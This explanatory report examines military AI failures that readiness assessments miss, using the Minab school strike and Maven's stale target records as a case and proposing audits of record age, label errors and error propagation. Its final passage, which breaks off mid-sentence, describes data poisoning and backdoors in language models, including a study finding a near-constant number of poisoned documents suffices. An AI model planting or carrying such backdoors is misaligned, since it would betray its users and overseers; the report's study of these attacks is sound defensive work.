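# Failures of military AI that readiness assessments miss, and how to measure them before deployment

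## What readiness assessments ask and what they leave out

A readiness assessment is a formal judgement, before fielding, that a technology or system is mature enough to use. Armed forces make these judgements early because a radar that works on a bench may fail at sea, after the navy has built a ship around it. The most common measure is the Technology Readiness Level (TRL), a scale from 1 to 9 for the maturity of a technology. Engineers devised it for hardware, but militaries now also use it, along with field trials, for systems that contain artificial intelligence. An AI system can do well on the TRL scale and in field trials while its data are wrong, its errors fall mostly on one group or place, its accuracy is slipping, or its operators trust it too much or too little.

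### The TRL scale

NASA created the scale in the 1970s, and it was formalised in 1989, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, did much to spread it through the Pentagon. In 1999 GAO's *Best Practices* applied the scale to technologies when developers built them into products, and noted that the Air Force Research Laboratory treated level 6 as an acceptable risk for launching a weapon programme. The Pentagon endorsed the scale in 2001. The National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels*, which follows GAO's later guidance, describes the steps roughly as follows.

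| Level | What the developers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles, observed and reported |
| 2 | A concept or an application |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function |
| 4 | Components that work in a laboratory |
| 5 | A laboratory-scale version that works |
| 6 | A pilot-scale prototype that works in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A full-scale prototype that works in a relevant environment |
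| 8 | A completed system that has passed its tests |
| 9 | A system in operation |

Agencies word the levels differently. The usual military version of level 7 requires a prototype in an operational environment. This is stricter than requiring a relevant environment, which only has to reproduce the stresses that matter.

The programme that wants the technology also organises the assessment. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023), a programme draws up a plan and picks a team, which identifies the critical technology elements, meaning the new or novel technologies the system needs to meet its requirements. The team assesses the maturity of each one and writes a report for the programme manager, who decides whether to go ahead, do more development or drop the technology. Most of this is recommended practice, but as of 2023 the law barred a major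 programme from passing Milestone B, the decision that commits it to engineering development, until a senior official used an independent review to certify that the technology had worked in a relevant environment. The department has separate readiness level descriptions for software. It also warns assessors that an organisation's culture and bias can affect the result.

Readiness assessments are worth doing. In 1999, GAO linked immature technology to late and over-budget products, and its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) repeats the warning for acquisitions ranging from weapons to nuclear facilities. A shared scale also lets managers who aren't specialists ask for the evidence behind a contractor's claim. But a readiness level records how far testing has moved from the laboratory towards the field, not how often the technology gives a wrong answer or in which cases.

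### Field trials and the heat of the Mojave

An operational test is a trial of a system by its intended users under realistic conditions. The tester watches soldiers try to do their jobs in the field with the whole system while an opponent tries to stop them, whereas a TRL assessor weighs evidence about one component.

Project Convergence Capstone 6 was a ten-day US Army exercise at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. It was officially an experiment, but it had most of the same elements. About 10,000 participants tried out more than 90 technologies and concepts, according to the military's own account, DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*. The main one was Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a prototype network of radios, computers, data and applications, some of them AI-backed, that is meant to give commanders a common picture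 of the battle.

The system's first problem was heat. Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026) reports that Starlink satellite terminals overheated and passed less data in temperatures above 100°F (38°C), and that soldiers draped wet T-shirts over the antennas to cool them. Kommersant's *Маневры Армии США с применением дронов и ИИ пошли не по сценарию* (2026), a Russian newspaper report that relays American coverage including The Wall Street Journal's, adds that servers overheated and batteries ran down and failed. It says the T-shirts did not help, but Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, who commanded the division in the exercise, told reporters that they cooled some antennas enough to function. His account is more reliable. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) takes its title from Ellis's description of the system.

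Field trials exist to find faults like this one. The soldier holding the terminal can tell at once that something is wrong. Engineers can identify the cause and reproduce it in a heat chamber, and it affects every terminal of the same make in much the same way. A cheap fix may be enough. Brig. Gen. Shane Taylor, who runs the Army's network programmes, argued for trying such fixes before paying "quadruple the cost" for hardened equipment.

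The exercise revealed less about the AI itself. Soldiers flew their drones for short periods and made little use of the autonomous functions or AI tools, according to Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, which also relays reporting from The Wall Street Journal. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) fits that account, since the soldiers it quotes picked out targets themselves from the video feed. Hardware problems, such as a drone landing because it is too hot, don't show how well the drone's software recognises a tank.

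### Why a learned model is harder to vouch for

Programmers write the rules that a conventional program follows. A machine-learning model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the right answers on a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so nobody can read through them to look for gaps. Developers instead test the model on examples it has not seen, usually from the same source as the training data, and count a good score as success.

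Doing well on an ordinary test is a low bar. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications* (Novak, 2021) illustrates this with an experiment in which Google researchers trained fifty versions of one image-recognition model by the same process. All fifty did well on the ordinary test. On stress tests that used altered images, their performance varied greatly, and some versions that handled pixelated images did badly on high-contrast ones. The models date from 2020 or before, but the same problem applies to newer models because no test can distinguish two models that differ only on inputs it does not contain.

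A demonstration has the same limit. An engineer who sees a terminal work at 35°C and shut down at 43°C knows roughly where the threshold is. But an image classifier that succeeds on open desert and in a town may still fail at the edge of the town, because no physical law relates its answer on one picture to its answer on the next. A model can therefore reach TRL 7 and still fail on unfamiliar inputs, as Browne and Bailey (2025) also argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*.

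The general name for the problem is distribution shift, which means any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Novak calls it data shift and separates three kinds. Here *x* is the input, such as an image of a vehicle, and *y* is the right answer, such as "launcher" or "truck".

- In covariate shift the inputs change, so that P(*x*) in use differs from P(*x*) in training: the model learned on sand and now sees snow.
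- In prior probability shift the mix of right answers changes, P(*y*): launchers made up a tenth of the training images and make up a thousandth of the traffic.
- In concept drift the link between the two changes, P(*y* | *x*): the enemy starts to carry ammunition in civilian lorries, and a picture that used to mean "harmless" no longer does.

### Four failures

The first failure concerns data integrity, the degree to which the data a system learns from or runs on are correct, current, complete and free of tampering. Even if its software works perfectly, a route planner can send a convoy to a bridge that floods destroyed last month because its map still shows the bridge.

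A system has algorithmic bias when its errors or advice differ systematically between groups, places or countries in ways the task does not justify. For example, a program that transcribes intercepted radio traffic might garble one dialect three times as often as another, causing analysts to misjudge the people who speak it. Novak's examples are civilian, including an Amazon recruiting tool that was biased against women. He stresses how hard such bias is to spot for people working on the project that introduced it.

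Model drift is a change in a system's performance over time. One cause is distribution shift, which is a change in the world the system operates in. For example, a scout platoon in the Mojave had put sunshades over its Bradley fighting vehicles to thwart drones, an early Russian and Ukrainian adaptation. A recogniser trained on pictures of bare vehicles may start to miss the covered ones. Drift can also occur when someone replaces or retrains the model, so a software update can change a system's behaviour overnight even if the world has not changed.

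The last failure lies in human-machine interaction, which covers how people read, accept, question and override a system's output, and how well the two perform together. One example is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows, or could have shown, that it is wrong. A sapper might walk on because his mine detector's screen shows clear ground, although he can see freshly dug earth in front of him. He may also make the opposite error and ignore an alarm over a real mine after a morning of alarms over tin cans.

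These failures overlap. If only one side's vehicles carry sunshades, drift will look like bias because the misses will be concentrated on that side. Stale records are a data fault, but if an operator with a newer photograph accepts the old entry, the failure is also a human one. The four labels are useful because each kind of failure needs a different measurement, and a single accident may well need several of these measurements.

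### Error rates, and what a clean run proves

To score a detector, testers need ground truth, the independently established right answer for each case. This is easy to get on a test range, where the testers placed the targets themselves. In war, establishing it may take weeks, and sometimes nobody ever does.

Once testers know the ground truth, the two most important numbers are the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, and the miss rate, which is the share of real targets that it fails to flag. Suppose testers show a detector 1,000 harmless lorries and 50 missile launchers, and it flags 30 of the lorries and misses 5 of the launchers. Its false-alarm rate is 30/1,000, or 3%, and its miss rate is 5/50, or 10%. Its overall accuracy is 96.7%, only slightly higher than the 95.2% that a detector would score if it never flagged anything.

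A change of setting can make a system much less useful even if its error rates stay the same. In the trial, 45 of the 75 flags were right. At the same error rates, a detector beside a road with 100 launchers among 100,000 lorries will flag about 90 launchers and 3,000 lorries, so only about one flag in 34 will be right. The crew will soon learn to disregard it. This kind of change in the proportion of launchers is called prior probability shift.

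Rare failures raise a further difficulty, because a trial may contain none. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials with no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3. After 300 clean trials, testers can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the system handles 10,000 images a day, it could still fail on up to about 100 of them. To show a rate below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 clean trials. For a single successful demonstration, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95%, so the demonstration provides almost no information about the failure rate.

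Even these modest claims assume that the trials are independent samples of the conditions the system will meet. 300 frames from one video of one tank are closer to one trial than to 300. Suppose all 300 clean trials took place in daylight and a fifth of the missions will be at night. The bound for day missions is 1%, but there is no bound for night missions, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 21%. Trials rarely match use exactly. In the Mojave, one infantryman had flown Anduril's Bolt-M drone at less than half of its advertised range of over 12 miles. Soldiers there generally kept their flights short, partly because they shared the airspace with the rest of the division, so those flights are sound evidence only about short flights.

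### What testers cannot see and what they seldom look for

Trials cannot catch some of these failures. Conditions keep changing after a test ends, adversaries will try things no tester thought of, and failures rarer than about 3/*n* can go unseen in *n* trials, however well chosen. These limits are not the fault of operational testing. The remedy is monitoring after fielding, and Novak advises programmes to plan from the start for both monitoring and regular retraining.

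Testers could find much of the rest, but they miss it because nobody has asked them to look. DefenseScoop reports that the Army's evaluators in the Mojave paired soldiers' reports with data from the systems, such as network metrics. When a soldier complained of a buggy application, the evaluators checked the logs to find out why. This is a good method for faults that soldiers notice. But if the software plots an enemy platoon two kilometres from its true position, soldiers may not complain and the log may look normal.

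The opposing force at Fort Irwin carried instruments, so evaluators could in principle have compared its real positions with those on the screen and calculated a miss rate. They could also have broken the errors down by terrain or vehicle type, or planted a few false records beforehand and counted how many the staff caught. DefenseScoop's account of their method includes no such measurement, though the Army had not published its results by 11 August. The soldiers had also had little time to train with the drones, and contractors had to stay out of the training area, so one manufacturer could not immediately tell operator error from malfunction.

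The official scales give testers little reason to look further. MITRE's *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026), from a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, lists readiness levels for technology, manufacturing, procurement commitment, requirements and "warfighter" adoption, with one for software to follow. None of them is named for data, bias or drift. The adoption scale concerns people, but it measures whether troops are willing and able to take up a technology, and a unit that trusts every output would presumably score well on willingness. The human readiness levels that the Pentagon adopted in August 2025 are more relevant, since they rate a technology's readiness for safe and effective human use.

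Time is also short. Officials declared the Mojave exercise a success on the day it ended, and Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, reported that by 21 September a corps in Texas was already receiving the system. The first two divisions to try it had spent about a year on it, and officials and vendors expect later units to take less time.

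## The Minab school strike and out-of-date target records

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The strike was a failure of data integrity, because American target records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, although the school had probably stood behind its own walls since 2017.

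Nearly everything known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Bloomberg published a first report in June 2026, CNN followed in July, and Bloomberg published a longer investigation in September, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The official inquiry's findings went in April to US Central Command (Centcom), which had carried out the strike, and do not appear to have been made public by early December. The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that senior officials meant to withhold them until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The US has not formally accepted responsibility, although a preliminary assessment found it at fault within two weeks of the strike, according to Michigan Public (2026).

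The number of dead is uncertain. Bloomberg reported nearly 200 in June, but in September it reported more than 150, including at least 123 children. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives at least 157, including 120 pupils and at least 26 staff. In a July letter, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reports of at least 175. Iranian sources also conflict. CNN quotes state media as reporting that 168 children and 14 adults died, while the Iranian newspaper *Kayhan*, citing the Fars news agency, reports 168 dead in total, about 120 of them pupils. *Kayhan*'s figure for children is closer to the other counts.

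### How the record stayed wrong

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the American database of potential targets, as Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* explains. The authoritative version, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering updates by hand. The move to its more automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule, according to a June Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). GAO judged in 2020 that MIDB was "unable to meet current needs". The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the national database, both for targets and for places that American forces must not strike.

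The school's land had once been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images suggest that the walls and entrances separating it from the base were in place by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school operated openly, but nobody changed its entry in the database.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst reviewing possible targets noticed the changes and noted them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to MIDB, so the note never reached commanders. According to Bloomberg's sources, at least two of the systems analysts use to comment on imagery have historically lacked that link. Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the main record. The missing link explains only part of the failure, because later reviewers could have corrected the entry by hand.

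Targeting officials were also using imagery that nobody had updated for seven years, according to a New York Times report that Bloomberg cites. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds that the imagery did not show the school. This is odd because commercial images already showed the walls and playground by early 2019, seven years before the strike. Perhaps the picture was already old when someone loaded it into the system, or perhaps it did show these features and nobody recognised them as signs of a school.

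The last chances to catch the mistake came shortly before the war, when, CNN reported, senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. According to two sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the opening of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's first report, describes repeated warnings to re-verify the intelligence. As CNN describes them, the warnings concerned the age of the intelligence, so a commander could have read one without learning that this building was now a school, which re-checking the site would have revealed.

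Joint doctrine also includes target vetting, in which officials assess the intelligence behind a target, review any disagreements about it and look at new imagery. Vetting is optional, though a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the first day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets beforehand, but it remains unclear whether it used this process, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

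According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers would normally have looked over the targets once more in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, which was the check most likely to reveal the change. But a reviewer with an old record and no recent picture beside it had little reason to suspect a change and request the comparison.

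### What Maven does and what staff expected of it

Palantir, an American software company, makes the Maven Smart System, which military staff use to plan and coordinate operations. It combines more than 150 data inputs that would otherwise be spread over many systems. Staff used to need hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the aims of an operation. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this work in several minutes with Maven, according to people involved in the Pentagon's review.

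Anthropic's language model Claude was embedded in the Maven platform, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to press reports summarised by The Decoder. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on strikes, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can also recognise objects in images, with about 60% accuracy compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. However, officials trace the Minab error to the database entry.

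The Minab site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven comes between the original intelligence and later review, so the error passed through it to the people who had to approve the strike. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is not clear why they expected this.

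Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users quite often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

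Palantir may well be right about the contract, but an old record can go through unchecked if the supplier does not check the data and users believe that the software does. CNN, however, reports that the databases did produce warnings. If CNN and Bloomberg are both right, some staff were waiting for Maven to alert them while their superiors were passing over warnings from the databases.

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies, but without a count of the stale records it missed, this is little evidence of how well it works. The Yeshiva World reports that Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. An analyst has to correct them, or the next system that draws on MIDB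 will receive the same error.

### Less time and fewer reviewers

Officials named two other causes besides the old data and the reliance on Maven, one of which was speed. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, and missiles and aircraft hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials said this demand left less time to finalise targets. The senators object in their letter that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, which suggests there was time to re-check at least the oldest records.

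The other cause was a shortage of staff assigned to reduce civilian harm. The Pentagon had built up its civilian harm mitigation teams after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of them, cutting several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total, sources told Bloomberg. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision not to involve them in planning.

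Such a review was routine by then, though not mandatory. It includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target and could have given planners a source of information outside MIDB. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists such teams among the safeguards US forces had adopted in recent years, along with using several intelligence sources. Bloomberg's reporters say it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the school.

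The shortage of skilled staff began before Hegseth's cuts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told Bloomberg that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### How far AI was to blame

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common kind of human error in wartime. Sources in an early Semafor report also blamed people. Six months later, officials told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed. These accounts are compatible, because software that introduces no errors of its own can still make people less careful about errors in its inputs. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026)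 cites former officials who said the AI systems in the war largely did what their makers had programmed them to do.

The best reason not to put most of the blame on AI is that out-of-date records are an old problem. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that some American targeting data on Syria in the mid-2010s proved to be 10 or 20 years old, and that staff worked double shifts to update it manually. At Minab, human reviewers missed the error several times in the years after 2019, when they were not under wartime pressure to work quickly.

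AI lets a military act on bad records faster, and Lawfare argues that it lets bad data produce bad results at unprecedented speed and scale. Suppose that 1% of the records on a target list are wrong and nobody catches them. A force that strikes 50 targets a day will hit a wrong site every two days on average, while one that strikes 1,000 will hit ten a day. The faster force will also have less time to check each site unless it adds reviewers. Minab was mainly a failure of record-keeping and command, but Maven contributed by speeding up the work and giving some staff the false impression that something was checking the data.

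A test of the software alone would probably have missed the problem. Testers would load a set of records, ask Maven for a target list and compare its output with the right answers. If they took those answers from MIDB, Maven would be marked correct for describing the school as a naval facility. Checking that Maven could read MIDB correctly would not have helped, because the broken link was earlier, between the analyst's tool and MIDB. Maven's TRL would not have revealed the problem either, since Maven was already central to American operations and so at level 9.

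### Measuring the records before a war

Centcom and the DIA could have measured how out of date the target records were in peacetime, without examining Maven's code. The numbers in the following examples are illustrative unless a source is named.

The easiest thing to measure is the age distribution of the records. Assessors should calculate a record's age from the latest observation that supports its classification, not from when someone last opened the file or uploaded a picture, since the picture itself may be old. They should report the median age and the age of the oldest tenth for each country, because an acceptable average for the whole database could have hidden the 20-year-old records on Syria.

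Ages can also give a rough estimate of how many records are wrong. Suppose that each site has a constant chance λ per year of changing its function. The chance that it has not changed after *a* years is e^(−λ*a*), so the chance that its record is wrong is

P(wrong) = 1 − e^(−λ*a*)

If 1% of sites change function each year, then λ = 0.01, and the share of ten-year-old records that are wrong is 1 − e^(−0.01×10), or about 9.5%. A list of 1,000 such records would contain about 95 errors. Real lists mix old and new records, as in this example with the same rate of change:

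| Age of record | Number of records | Share expected to be wrong | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 500 | 1.0% | 5 |
| 5 years | 250 | 4.9% | 12 |
| 15 years | 250 | 13.9% | 35 |

The oldest quarter of the list contains about two-thirds of the errors, so staff with little time should start there. The estimate depends on an accurate λ, which will be higher in a growing town than in a desert. The estimate also counts every change equally, although only some of the 95 errors would put civilians in danger. A barracks that has become a depot, for example, is still a military site.

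A second measurement is the share of records that analysts have re-verified within a set time:

Re-verified share = records confirmed on new evidence in the last *T* months ÷ all records on the list

Analysts reviewed the Minab building several times after 2019, so a count of reviews would have made its record look well maintained. A record should count as re-verified only if an analyst has looked at recent evidence, stated what the site is now and entered the answer in the main database. Even then the analyst may be wrong, so the share of re-verified records measures effort and needs a separate accuracy check.

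Commanders also need to know how fast their staff can re-verify records. After relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, American intelligence staff set out to update several thousand outdated targets there, and updating the critical information alone took more than a year, according to Bloomberg's sources. Suppose analysts have re-verified 620 of 1,000 targets in the past year and can do 20 more a day. They need 19 days to finish the other 380. If the president wants to attack in five days, they will finish 100 and leave 280 unchecked. A commander who learns this in advance can ask for more analysts, or postpone or cancel the strikes on those 280 targets.

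To find out how many records are actually wrong, assessors need a random audit. They draw a sample from the list, obtain fresh imagery of each site and have analysts classify it without seeing the existing label, because people who know that a building is supposed to be a barracks may see a barracks. If 18 of 300 records turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 6%, with a 95% margin of about

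1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 300) ≈ 2.7 percentage points

A list of 1,000 targets would then contain between 33 and 87 errors. If the sampled records are all about eight years old, the audit also gives a λ of −ln(0.94)/8, or nearly 0.8% a year.

Even if an audit of 300 records found no errors, the 3/*n* rule would still allow about ten wrong sites in a list of 1,000. Assessors can improve their odds of finding errors by sampling old records and sites close to housing more heavily, and weighting the results to get an overall rate. An office block may look the same from above after a school moves in, so imagery alone could miss the change. Checks against public maps and school websites would help with such cases.

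Assessors can run a propagation test, a kind of planted-error trial, to find out why a correction fails to arrive, which none of these measurements shows. They enter known changes in one system, such as the tool in which the analyst left the 2019 remark, and time how long each takes to reach the main database. In the Minab case, the remark had not reached it after more than six years.

A small propagation test is enough to detect a link that is missing altogether. If a link delivered half of all remarks, the chance that none of ten would arrive would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so losing all ten is strong evidence of a serious break. Partial delivery needs more careful reporting. Suppose that assessors plant 20 changes, and six reach the database within 30 days, taking four days on average. Reporting an average delay of four days would be misleading because it leaves out the 14 changes that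 did not arrive. The assessors should report that 30% arrived within 30 days.

A propagation test needs dummy sites or a separate copy of the database, so that a planted error never reaches a real target list. A copy may lack some of the live system's connections. Staff who know about the test may be unusually diligent, so assessors should plant the changes at unannounced times and follow them through the ordinary procedures. In a second letter, from late July, U.S. senators asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target and what happens after a report. The test would show whether such procedures work in practice.

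Planted errors can also test the belief among Centcom's staff that Maven would catch old data. Assessors could put 40 stale records among 400 targets in an exercise and ask a staff to prepare strikes with Maven under realistic time pressure. If the staff and Maven together flag only ten of the stale records, they have missed 75% and the belief is false. The assessors should also record what commanders do after a warning. If the staff flag 30 of the 40 and commanders approve strikes on 25 of those anyway, software that produces more warnings will not help much.

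## Experiments with mislabelled and poisoned training data

Data integrity can also fail before a system handles any operational data. The record behind the Minab strike was correct until it went out of date, but a training image may be mislabelled from the start. Since the training and test labels usually come from the same source, a careless labelling team can teach a model a mistake and then mark it as correct in testing. An adversary with access to the data can do more harm by choosing which mistakes the model learns and when it makes them.

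### How wrong labels arise

Developers of large datasets often label them automatically or pay crowds of online workers to do it, and both methods produce errors. Some pictures are blurred, and others show two objects when the form accepts one answer. Sometimes nobody has defined the categories. RVL-CDIP, the standard test for programs that sort scanned documents, contains 400,000 pages from tobacco lawsuits in 16 categories. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports that the dataset's makers never published criteria for these categories. Suggested labels can also mislead workers, who were more likely to choose a label they had been shown, according to *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), though the effect was weak or absent for some datasets.

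Checking every label by hand is expensive. Confident learning, a method set out in *Confident Learning* (2019), uses a model's predicted probabilities to estimate how many labels are wrong and choose which to check first.

1. Analysts split the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model has already seen the labels it is checking.
2. For each class, they calculate the average probability that the models give to that class on images labelled with it. This average becomes the threshold for the class.
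3. If an image labelled "lorry" gets a probability for "launcher" above the launcher threshold, they count it as a probable launcher with the wrong label. If it passes several thresholds, the most probable class counts.
4. They turn the counts into a table of given labels against probable true ones. The estimated error rate is 1 minus the share of images for which the two agree.
5. They rank the images by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label, and flag as many of the lowest as the error rate implies.

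Suppose the table for a set of 1,000 images shows 480 launchers and 490 lorries correctly labelled, 20 lorries labelled as launchers and 10 launchers labelled as lorries. The estimated error rate is 1 − (0.48 + 0.49), or 3%, so the analysts flag the 30 images with the lowest margins. If an image is labelled "lorry" but the model gives it a 5% chance of being a lorry and a 95% chance of being a launcher, its margin is −0.90 and it will be near the top of the list.

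The method assumes that the chance of a particular labelling error depends only on the true class. This is partly reasonable, since people mistake tigers for cheetahs more often than for CD players. But a labeller is more likely to mislabel a distant or half-hidden tiger, and the model may be unsure about the same pictures.

### What audits have found

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Five online workers then checked each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets and ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set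 of doodles. It was nearly 6% for ImageNet, the best-known set of photographs.

These rates are minimums, because nobody checked the labels that the method had not flagged. But they include disputed labels as well as plain mistakes. Of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet, the workers agreed on a different single label for only 1,428. For the rest, they saw both objects, saw neither or could not agree.

On average, only 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. The method sometimes flagged a correct label on an unusual picture, such as "airplane" on a view of a runway from inside a cockpit. Testers who delete flagged images without looking at them may therefore remove the unusual views that a military recogniser most needs to handle.

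Newer audits have found higher error rates. Larson and Leach reviewed all of RVL-CDIP and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, from 1.5% of résumés to 31.3% of letters. Yet the best published model scores 98.8% on it, which means it disagrees with only 1.2% of the test labels. If the test pages have the same error rate as the whole set, 89.5% of their labels are right. Even if the model was right every time it disagreed, it classified at most 89.5% + 1.2% = 90.7% of the pages correctly and reproduced a wrong label on at least 9.3%.

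Two other defects probably help models do this. About 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data, so a model can repeat an answer it has already seen. Most pages also carry identification codes from the lawsuits, and a program that used only features of these codes reached 69% accuracy. Thirteen models that Larson and Leach retrained with all the defects fixed became 0.9 to 2.9 points more accurate.

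In object detection, where a model has to find every object in a picture and draw a box around it, the usual labelling error is a missing label. Penquitt and colleagues had workers re-annotate four standard datasets, which raised the number of labelled objects by between 5% and 60%. The largest rise was in KITTI, a set of street scenes, where the workers found 22,710 missing objects. Only 961 of these were at least 40 pixels high and clear enough for the workers to be confident, and KITTI's makers had deliberately left some areas unlabelled. A driverless car may not need the others, but a drone operator looking for distant, camouflaged launchers cares about small and half-hidden objects. A test with such gaps will count a false alarm each time the detector correctly finds an unlabelled object.

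Automatic tools find only some of these errors. Penquitt and colleagues report that methods that did well on artificial errors did poorly on real ones, so testing an audit tool on randomly planted errors will overstate its performance. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found a mismatch between the errors that confident learning identified in a set of small photographs and those that people recognised.

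Audits that look only where a model failed have the opposite bias. Developers often build hard test sets by keeping the examples that models get wrong, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that this concentrates label errors. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of document understanding, drew its corrections from questions where one system's confident answer had been marked wrong. This method found mistakes efficiently but did not measure the overall error rate.

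Checking a random sample of the unflagged labels solves this problem. Suppose a tool flags 400 of 10,000 labels, and reviewers find that 200 of them are wrong. They then check 500 of the other 9,600 at random and find ten errors, or 2%, which implies about 192 errors among the 9,600. The estimated error rate for the whole dataset is 392/10,000, or 3.9%, almost twice the rate based on the flagged labels alone. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 2.7% to 5.1%.

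### Why a 3% label error rate matters

Suppose a vendor's two-class detector really is right 99% of the time, and the buyer scores it against labels of which 3% are wrong at random. The detector agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its apparent accuracy is

0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.9606, or about 96%

Even a perfect detector would score only 97%. The buyer can correct for label errors if he knows their rate, *e*:

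true accuracy = (apparent accuracy − *e*) ÷ (1 − 2*e*)

With *e* at 3%, this gives 99%. But if the buyer knows only that *e* is between 2% and 4%, the answer could be from 98% to 100%, so the test cannot confirm the vendor's claim. The correction also fails if the detector has learned the labellers' mistakes, as the models tested on RVL-CDIP seem to have done. The detector's score will then be too high instead of too low.

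Label errors distort the measured miss rate most when targets are rare. If a test set contains 1,000 lorries and 100 launchers, and 3% of each are randomly mislabelled as the other, 30 lorries and 97 launchers will be labelled "launcher". A perfect detector will then appear to miss 30 of 127 launchers, or 24%. Retraining the detector to reduce this apparent miss rate would teach it to classify lorries as launchers.

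### The 250-document experiment

In data poisoning, an adversary plants or alters training examples so that a model learns something useful to the adversary. One result is a backdoor, or trojan, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or a marking on a vehicle.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (internal numbers), and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers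 put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

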